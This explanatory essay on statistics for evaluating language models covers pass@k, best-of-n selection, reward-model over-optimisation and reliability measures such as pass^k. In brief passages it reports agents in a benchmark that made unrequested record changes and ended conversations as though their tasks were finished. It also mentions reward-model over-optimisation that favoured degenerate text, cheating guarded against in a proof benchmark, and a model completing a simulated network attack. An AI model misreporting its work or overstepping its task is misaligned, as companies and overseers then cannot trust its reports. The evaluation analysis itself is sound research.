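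A loss of variety seems to explain only part of the effect. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's. Distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model, instead produced a pass@k curve well above the base model's at every k.

### Lucky guesses

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that, on problems with numeric answers, a model with many attempts can find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 such guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

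The paper's alternative is Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's completions are correct. A random guesser scores zero at any substantial τ, and Cover@τ ranks popular training algorithms differently than pass@1 does. But a high τ excludes problems the model rarely solves, whether by correct reasoning or by guessing, so Cover@τ doesn't settle whether the base model can solve the hardest problems.

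Yue and colleagues checked whether rare correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, they read every correct answer to the problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model did so on 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model on 4 of 6. They also found similar crossings in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. This is good evidence that the base models' rare successes are not all guesses, although the AIME check covers only a few problems.

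Wen, Liu and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each chain of reasoning several times.

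When they scored only the answers, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. But with the reasoning scored too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

The trained model's lead was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solves most problems within a few tries, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The results also depend on the judge, which sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand, but a judge that was even slightly stricter with the base model's less orderly writing would favour the trained model.

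### Longer training, larger models and agents

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped training too soon. Wen and colleagues attribute this suggestion to the developers of ProRL, a model with unusually prolonged reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared ProRL with its base model at very large k:

| Task | k | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs (a logic puzzle) | 1 | 4% | 28% |
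| Counting legs (a logic puzzle) | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On the leg-counting puzzle, going from one attempt to 1,024 raised ProRL's success rate by only two points and the base model's by 36. Prolonged training greatly improved success on a single attempt, but the base model still overtook ProRL when both had enough attempts.

The AIME result deserves less weight because its ten-point difference is three problems out of 30. Guessing is also a serious concern with 8,192 attempts per problem, because a model that guessed at random on only a tenth of its attempts would have a better than even chance of getting the correct answer at least once.

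Other work suggests that the outcome depends on the model and the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the AIME curves crossed for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to decoding settings. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, using controlled tasks, that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training data had not already covered the task heavily and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of the model's competence. The original training data often covers the tasks in standard mathematics and programming benchmarks heavily, which may be why these benchmarks produce so many ties and crossings.

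Several 2026 studies of agents favour the trained model. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for and combine information, and found that the agent's expected best score from two attempts exceeded the base model's from 16. According to the paper, the agent solves in two attempts problems that the base model cannot solve in 16. But the comparison is between averages, so it does not show this for any particular problem, and the base model could still catch up at several hundred attempts.

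*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) is stronger evidence, because it looked at how the gap changed with k. The trained agent's lead widened as k increased on tasks that require gathering information in several dependent steps, but not on simpler tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead as k grew, across three training algorithms and several base models.

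Milletarì and Kundu's agents showed no such lead at k = 20, so the difference isn't simply between agents and mathematics. A plausible explanation is that the base model very rarely succeeds when a task requires a long chain of dependent steps. If each of ten necessary steps succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Training that raises each step's success rate to 90% raises the whole task's to about 35%, and this improvement remains visible in best-of-k results until k is in the thousands, when both models are close to the maximum.

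### Which crossings hold up

Yang (2026) tested whether the published crossings were larger than chance would produce in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang therefore counted a crossing only if a confidence band covering all values of k at once showed the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public trained models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

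The token limit itself turned out to matter a great deal. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong. Yang tested the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base on the same 1,000 problems:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | visible, but not statistically supported |
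| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | statistically supported |

At the lowest token limit, a good part of the trained model's advantage came from finishing its answers. The token limit is part of the generation method, and changing it can change a comparison of maxima.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found that the base model clearly overtook two models with 1.5 billion parameters, first moving ahead between about 10 and 60 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss to the base model. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four variants of the same reinforcement learning algorithm and tested them on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model near 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

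The losses come from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Accuracy on hard problems improved on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces the crossings to problems that the model solved only occasionally before training and no longer solved afterward.

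A few such problems matter at large k because pass@k can be high even when each sample has a small chance of success. A problem with a success probability of 0.01 has a pass@256 of 92%, and lowering that probability to 0.0001 reduces pass@256 to 2.5%. The mean barely changes, because the problem contributed only 0.01. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also loses its chance of a lucky guess, so guessing may account for part of the deficit at k = 4,096.

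*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why training would have this drawback. In this theory, the model chooses among a fixed set of solution strategies, and training makes it more likely to choose those that succeed most often overall. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems and another solves the remaining 20%, and the base model uses each half the time. If training shifts this split to 90% and 10%, pass@1 rises from 50% to 74%, but pass@4 falls from 94% to 87% because the model now rarely tries the second strategy on the problems that need it.

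Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the loss reaches the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained model at large k. But the theory assumes that how well each strategy works on each problem is fixed. It therefore cannot represent a model that learns a new strategy or carries out an old one more accurately, so it does not rule out the gains reported for agents. Even within the theory, pass@1 can rise without any loss if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

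### Equal maxima and equal ability

If two methods have the same pass@256 on a benchmark, they solve about the same number of problems when given 256 attempts at each and a perfect answer checker, but not necessarily the same problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed all 256 attempts at them. Over the same period, other problems stopped being solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. A flat or falling total can therefore hide new abilities, and Yue and colleagues' aggregate curves alone could not rule them out.

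Showing that the base model could not have solved these problems is harder. A problem with a true success probability of 0.002 goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time, so a second set of 256 attempts from the unchanged base model would also solve some problems that the first set missed. Subtracting that number from the trained model's count of newly solved problems would give a fairer estimate of what training added.

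Methods with equal maxima can also differ greatly in how easily they succeed. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts and one that solves it every time can both count as able to do it, but the first needs 20 times as many attempts per success and a way to recognise the good one. An observed tie may be partly noise, especially with few samples.

A tie at one k does not imply a tie at another. The invented methods A and B tie only at k = 13, and a trained model that matches its base at k = 20 may be ahead or behind at k = 1,000. Milletarì and Kundu add that pass@k describes sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor limits what further training could achieve. A base model's pass@256 is therefore not an upper bound on what a model trained from it can do, even if many trained models have so far stayed below it.

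## When the maximum can be used

Someone who draws k samples gets the expected maximum reward, max@k, only if they can tell which sample is best. The selector, which picks the output to keep, may be a test, a reward model, a vote or a person. If it doesn't always pick the best sample, max@k is only an upper bound on the user's expected reward.

### Tasks with an exact check

Some tasks come with a check that determines whether an output is correct. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a checker that accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, do nearly the same for code. On such tasks, users can keep sampling until an output passes, so they can achieve the success rate that pass@k measures.

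Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each of the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt at each.

However, the tests came with the benchmark. An engineer with a new bug often has no test for a correct fix until someone writes one, and for that engineer 56% is an upper bound. Whether a user can attain the maximum can therefore depend on whether they have such a test.

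Test results can also be wrong, and repeated sampling magnifies some of these errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave different results when run again on the same code. If each wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing such a suite by luck, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 250 wrong patches will pass. Removing the unreliable problems from SWE-bench Lite changed the results little. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct for 35 of the 122 problems that could be checked, which makes the measured maximum too low.

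### Finding the best sample without a check

On mathematical word problems, the evaluator has an answer key and the user does not. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. They then compared coverage, which is their name for pass@k averaged over problems, with the accuracy of answers that a realistic selector picked. The right-hand column gives the selector that gained most from the extra samples:

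| Samples per problem | At least one correct answer | Selected answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Taking a hundred times as many samples raised the maximum by 15.5 points, but raised the score of the answer a user would receive by less than one point. The three methods for selecting that answer were a majority vote over final answers, choosing the answer a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by reward model scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.

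The accuracy of a majority vote levels off because, with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If the correct answer has probability 5% and one wrong answer has 30%, more samples make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. A reward model can in principle select a rare correct answer, but it must rank that answer above thousands of wrong ones, so it fails if it overrates even one of them badly enough.

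Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K. Of these, 96 were sound, so a better selector would have had sound reasoning to find.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of selector. It discards answers that appear rarely among the n samples, then submits the k remaining answers that the reward model scores highest. The method counts as successful if any of the k is right, which suits a user who can check a few answers but not all n. The filter removes rare answers that the reward model overrates, and ranking the rest by reward can place a less common answer above the most common one.

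They prove that majority voting and ordinary best-of-n can both keep failing however large n becomes, while their procedure does not get worse with more samples. It also beat both in their experiments on mathematics problems. The guarantee holds only if there are enough samples for the correct answer to appear repeatedly and the reward model scores that answer accurately. An answer with probability 1 in 1,000 therefore takes thousands of samples. The procedure helps most when the correct answer is fairly common but not the most common, and much less with the very rare correct answers that raise coverage at 10,000 samples.

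### When one reward model both selects and scores

Suppose an evaluator scores 16 outputs with a reward model, keeps the highest and reports its score. The reported score will be too high even if the reward model is right on average. An output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and choosing the highest score favours both.

The simplest case is a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of an output with a known proxy score:

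mean + (proxy score − mean) × true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

The fraction at the end is the real share of the apparent gain. When the two variances are equal it is one half, whatever the number of samples. The next table applies the formula to the best of 16 outputs, for a method whose true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Standard deviation of noise | Real share of the gain | Best proxy score | True reward of that output |
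|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The least accurate reward model gives the highest maximum and selects the worst output. Inaccurate scoring can also distort comparisons between methods. If two methods have the same true rewards, but the reward model is less accurate on one method's outputs because they are unlike the reward model's training data, that method will have the higher reported maximum.

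The mean of unselected samples does not have this problem, because the noise averages out. But a guidance method that steers generation with a reward model favours text that the model overrates. If the evaluator scores the samples with the same model, even the mean is inflated.

The remedy is to use the proxy reward to pick one of the n outputs for each input, then score that output with a separate true reward that played no part in the choice. The true reward could come from a hidden set of tests, a human judge or a different reward model. The average score over inputs estimates what a user with this selector would get.

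The second scorer can also be noisy, as long as its errors average zero and are unrelated to the first scorer's. Two reward models trained on the same preference data may share a fault, such as scoring long answers too high, in which case some of the inflation remains.

This selected reward is useful to report beside the mean and maximum of the true reward. In the table's third row, the selected reward is 1.25, the mean is 0 and the maximum is 1.77, so the selector achieves about 71% of the possible gain over the mean.

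### Too many samples

In the noise model, a larger n always improves the selected output, though by less than the proxy score rises. With real reward models, a larger n can make the output worse. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. They used a proxy to pick the best of n outputs, then scored that output with the gold model. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call over-optimisation.

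For best-of-n, they found that the gain in gold score follows the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity d measures how far selection moves the outputs away from the method's usual ones. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be very gradual. If the peak came at n = 16, the gain would stay positive until n reached about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000 with good accuracy.

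Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Later experiments with other models gave similar results to these from 2022. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and saw the same rise and fall. When they instead trained a model against the proxy, it produced text that kept repeating phrases such as "quality and quality". The proxy gave this text a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9. They reduced the damage from best-of-n by subtracting a penalty where the reward model was uncertain.

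*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for how much preference data the proxy had. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in results. All three sets of experiments use a large model in place of people. They therefore measure how well one model imitates another, and the peak for human judgement could come at a different n.

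### Is best-of-n a good selection rule?

A reward model that is nearly always right can still make best-of-n fail if n is large enough. Suppose the model scores every output correctly except for one useless answer, which it rates above everything else, and a single sample gives this answer one time in 1,000. Best-of-n returns the useless answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 5,000.

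*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the method's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is in ordinary sampling, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most n times as large, and the root-mean-square error is at most √n × ε.

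Against this, a larger n makes it more likely that a good output is among the candidates. The expected true reward falls short of a good target method's by at most roughly

C/n + √n × ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is the coverage coefficient, which is large if the target's typical outputs are rare for the method being sampled. The first term shrinks with n and the second grows, so there is a best n in between.

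Even at the best n, the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3) in some cases, while the best possible algorithm achieves order ε. With ε = 0.001 and constants ignored, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that reaches the better rate by accepting outputs at random, with a probability that rises with how far their score exceeds a threshold. This limits how many times more likely any output can become. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of their algorithm did not decline.

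Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict from different assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | high expected true reward | high win rate against an ordinary sample |
| Reward model's error | mean squared difference from the true reward | how often it orders two outputs wrongly |
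| Distance to the target method | average ratio of the two methods' probabilities | how much of the target's probability exceeds M times the original's |
| Best-of-n at the best n | can fall well short of optimal | optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n at very large n | over-optimises | over-optimises |

Sriraman and Block argue that a numerical true reward may not mean much, because developers train reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs. Stretching the proxy's scale also changes its squared error without changing which output best-of-n chooses. They add that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated algorithm in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

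The difference in goals explains much of the disagreement. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a reward of 100 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1. Missing that output lowers expected reward by 0.1 but lowers win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The hard cases for best-of-n in the earlier analysis depend on rare outputs like this.

For a chat assistant that people judge by comparing answers, the win rate seems the better goal. A search for one exceptional design is closer to Huang and colleagues' setting, because the size of a rare success matters. If the true reward is 0 or 1, the two goals agree, and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for both.

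A user cannot predict the best n from either analysis, because it depends on errors they cannot observe. An evaluator can look for it by measuring the true reward at several values of n. As a safeguard, Sriraman and Block also suggest picking at random from the top 1/M of samples instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With M = 16 and 1,600 samples, the pick would be from the top 100. Drawing more samples then no longer pushes the choice towards the most extreme scores.

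### Comparing methods at equal compute

A guided method, such as one that scores several continuations at every step, can cost much more per output than plain sampling. If it uses four times the compute, a fair comparison sets each guided sample against four plain ones. Suppose plain sampling succeeds 20% of the time on an input and the guided method 40%, and that an exact check is available:

| Compute, in plain samples | Plain sampling | Guided method |
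|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.0% (4 samples) | 40.0% (1 sample) |
| 16 | 97.2% (16 samples) | 87.0% (4 samples) |

The guided method loses at equal compute, although it would score higher, 87% to 59%, if each method drew four samples. On a single success-or-failure input, the same method wins at any budget, because the guided method wins only if its failure probability per sample is below (1 − p)^4, where p is the plain method's success probability per sample. Here the guided method would have to succeed more than 59% of the time.

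Without a way to check outputs, the plain method's extra samples may add little, and the guided method, with its 40% on a single output, is probably the better choice. The guided method is also worth its compute on inputs that plain sampling never solves. The comparison should also include the compute used for selection, since running a large reward model on every sample can take as much compute as generating the samples.

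Brown and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3 at equal compute. Counting arithmetic operations, the 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on GSM8K, MATH and a set of Lean proofs. On CodeContests the larger model was almost always better value. They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent program for all three models:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
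|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

These are 2024 prices. The comparison favours DeepSeek in one respect, because a user needs the benchmark's tests to know which of its five patches works, while the other two models submit only one patch each.

### Tasks that need only one success

The maximum is the right target when a user needs one good output, can recognise it, and loses little by discarding the rest. A mathematician who wants a proof does not care how many attempts failed before Lean accepted one. The same is true of a programmer looking for the fastest program that passes a set of tests. For an engineer searching for a design, whether the maximum is the right target depends on how the candidates are checked. A simulator's ranking is a proxy for real performance, so the top-ranked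 design still needs a physical test.

Developers can train a model for this purpose by optimizing max@k instead of the mean. When the reward is 0 or 1, a small increase in an input's success probability p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. For k = 8, that factor is 5.6 at p = 0.05 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, whereas it is 1 for every input when training for the mean. Training for max@k therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

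With graded rewards, each sample earns the amount by which it raises its group's maximum. In a group scoring 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the 0.9 sample earns 0.2 and the others earn nothing. Rewarding samples this way therefore encourages risk-taking.

Walder and Karkhanis trained models for the best of 8 samples, which raised success rates at k = 16 and slightly lowered them at k = 1, the trade described earlier. They had exact answers to check against. With a learned reward model, the same objective would also reward outputs that the model overrates, so over-optimisation would probably be worse.

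### When the one success is an attack

In dangerous tasks, the maximum can matter more than the mean because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test of an Anthropic model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

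If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. The average, about two-thirds of the attack completed, doesn't show this. The attacker also doesn't need a selector, because gaining control of the network shows that an attempt succeeded. The 30% estimate comes from only ten attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Over that range, the chance of at least one success in five attempts runs from 29% to over 99%.

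Retrying is easier in this test than in most real networks. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a failed attempt does not make the next one harder. For this reason, the AI Security Institute says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

The result also depends on the budget for each attempt, and performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

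### A maximum and its budget

Mathematical proofs can be checked exactly, which makes the maximum attainable, and mathematical research also shows how much the maximum depends on spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. To guard against cheating, which becomes a greater concern as the number of attempts grows, the checker rebuilds every submission in isolation and rejects any that alters the conjecture or adds an assumption.

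In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that it solved five problems at least once across all attempts:

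| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The maximum rose because of the three problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Retries made no difference on problems 74 and 126, where every attempt succeeded, or on the 56 problems where every attempt failed.

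Even the score of 2 depends on an accounting decision. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices at the time of the run, so Epoch's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The model disproved problem 1 during this run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it was over budget. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored 3.

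All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI puts the official run at roughly $20,000, but the figure would be nearer $37,000 if it used what the failed attempts actually spent. The other attempts cost at least $180,000 and solved two problems that the official run had not. Part of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, so it overstates what a search for new solutions would cost.

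Other groups have since solved more of the set. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That count is a maximum over every person and system that has tried. Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements of AI solutions often omit the number of attempts and the compute used. Without those figures, the count of 17 cannot be compared with the earlier count of 2.

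## The minimum and reliability

Some users cannot discard bad outputs. A company whose agent issues refunds has to deal with the wrong refunds too, so a high maximum is of little use to it. The mean can stay high even when a few outputs are terrible, as with the customer-service agent that occasionally deleted records. The expected minimum, min@k, measures how good the worst of k outputs is on average.

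### The distribution of the minimum

As before, let F(x) be the probability that one sample on a given input scores at most x. The worst of k samples scores above x only if all k do. If the samples are independent, this has probability (1 − F(x))^k, so the minimum is at most x with probability

1 − (1 − F(x))^k.

Suppose 5% of a method's outputs score 0.2 or less. The chance that the worst sample scores that low is 19% with 4 samples, 64% with 20, and 95% with 60. The minimum of k samples is the reward for the request that turns out worst, whether one person makes the same request k times or k people make it once each.

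The median of the lowest reward among 4 samples is at the 16th percentile of single-sample rewards. For 20 samples it is near the 3rd percentile, and for 100 it is below the 1st. Better typical outputs therefore hardly change the minimum when the number of samples, k, is large.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected minimum over k samples is pass^k, which equals p^k for a success rate of p and falls quickly even for good methods. A method with a 99% success rate succeeds on all 20 of 20 attempts 82% of the time. At a 95% success rate, this falls to 36%, and at 90%, to 12%.

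Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond pass@1* that the formula p^k assumes the runs are independent and share one success rate. They report systematic departures from this assumption in their own data. An outage that hits all of an evaluator's runs at once would violate it by making the runs succeed or fail together more often than the formula predicts.

### Scores where high is bad

Some scorers measure harm instead of quality, such as the toxicity of a text or the money lost through a mistake. The worst output then has the highest score, so the maximum describes the worst case, as the minimum does for a reward. Multiplying every score by −1 converts harm scores into rewards. The worst of k samples has a harm score of at most x with probability F(x)^k, the formula given earlier for the best reward.

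A well-known example is *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They had language models continue each prompt 25 times and scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They averaged the highest score for each prompt over all prompts to get the expected maximum toxicity. They also reported how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more, which is equivalent to pass@25 with a toxic output counted as a success.

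Neither figure shows how common toxic continuations are. If 3% of a model's continuations on a prompt are toxic, the probability that at least one of 25 is toxic is 53%. Quadrupling that share to 12% raises the probability only to 96%. The maximum also favours continuations that the classifier scores too high, just as best-of-n favours outputs that a reward model overrates. One harmless continuation with a mistakenly high score can set the result for its prompt.

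Whether the minimum score is the worst case also depends on whose interests the score represents. In the simulated attack on a corporate network described above, the attacker's best attempt is the worst case for the network's owner.

### Twenty attempts at the same business task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, the benchmark used above to compare the base and trained Qwen models. In each of its 507 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated user, looks up and changes records with software tools, and must follow a company's written policy. A program then compares the database with the one correct end state, so a missing, wrong or extra change makes the attempt fail. On 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

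They tested 18 models with 20 attempts at each task. The simulated user's wording varies between attempts, so the results include variation in the conversation as well as in the agent. These are four of the models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
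| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have mean rewards within a point of each other, well inside the standard errors of about two points. But Kimi-K3 sometimes passes and sometimes fails on four-fifths of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra gets the same result every time on three-quarters of them. Kimi-K3 can solve almost every task at least some of the time, whereas GPT-6 Astra can solve fewer tasks but can usually be relied on to solve them.

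The pass^20 figures include a little credit for tasks with 19 or 18 successes, except apparently for Claude Opus 5, whose 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507. Counting only perfect records gives 47.5% for Claude Opus 5, 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3, which doesn't change the overall comparison.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are equally good for a single attempt at a random task from this benchmark, but someone who could make 20 attempts and recognise a correct one would do much better with Kimi-K3. In this kind of work, a failed attempt can do damage. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and ended the conversation as though it had finished. In 43%, the database contained changes that the task did not call for. A company would often not know that it needed to try again, and it might have to undo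 unwanted changes first.

GPT-6 Astra's pattern is therefore easier to manage in unattended work. A company can find the kinds of task that the model always fails and give them to people. The company cannot do this with Kimi-K3, because most of that model's failures are on tasks that it passes on other attempts.

### Why pass^k is higher than the mean suggests

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. The measured value is much higher, at 47.5%, because the model's success rate is close to 100% on many tasks and close to zero on many others.

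Two invented benchmarks show the effect. On the first, a method succeeds half the time on every task. On the second, it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. The mean is 50% on both, but pass^20 is about one in a million on the first and 50% on the second.

For k above 1, the average of p^k over tasks is at least as high as the kth power of the average p, and the two are equal only if every task has the same p. This follows from Jensen's inequality because p^k curves upwards. Raising a probability to the 20th power leaves 1 unchanged but reduces 0.9 to 0.12, so nearly all of a benchmark's pass^20 comes from tasks where success is almost certain.

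Khanal and colleagues cite an older result with the same pattern. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25%. If every task had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been 2%.

Pass^k therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains. If Thinkingbox had another 507 tasks that every model always passed, Kimi-K3's pass^20 would rise from 17.6% to 58.8% without any change in the model. Comparing two methods by pass^k is informative only when both have attempted the same tasks.

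### Consistent success and consistent failure

pass^k depends on both ability and consistency, though people often use it to measure consistency. A method that fails every time is perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero.

In Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra and Mistral-Large-3 each gave the same result in all 20 attempts on exactly 378 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 of these every time and failed the other 147 every time, while Mistral-Large-3 failed all 378 every time. If consistency means getting the same result again, the two models are equally consistent, but their pass^20 figures are 46.9% and 0%.

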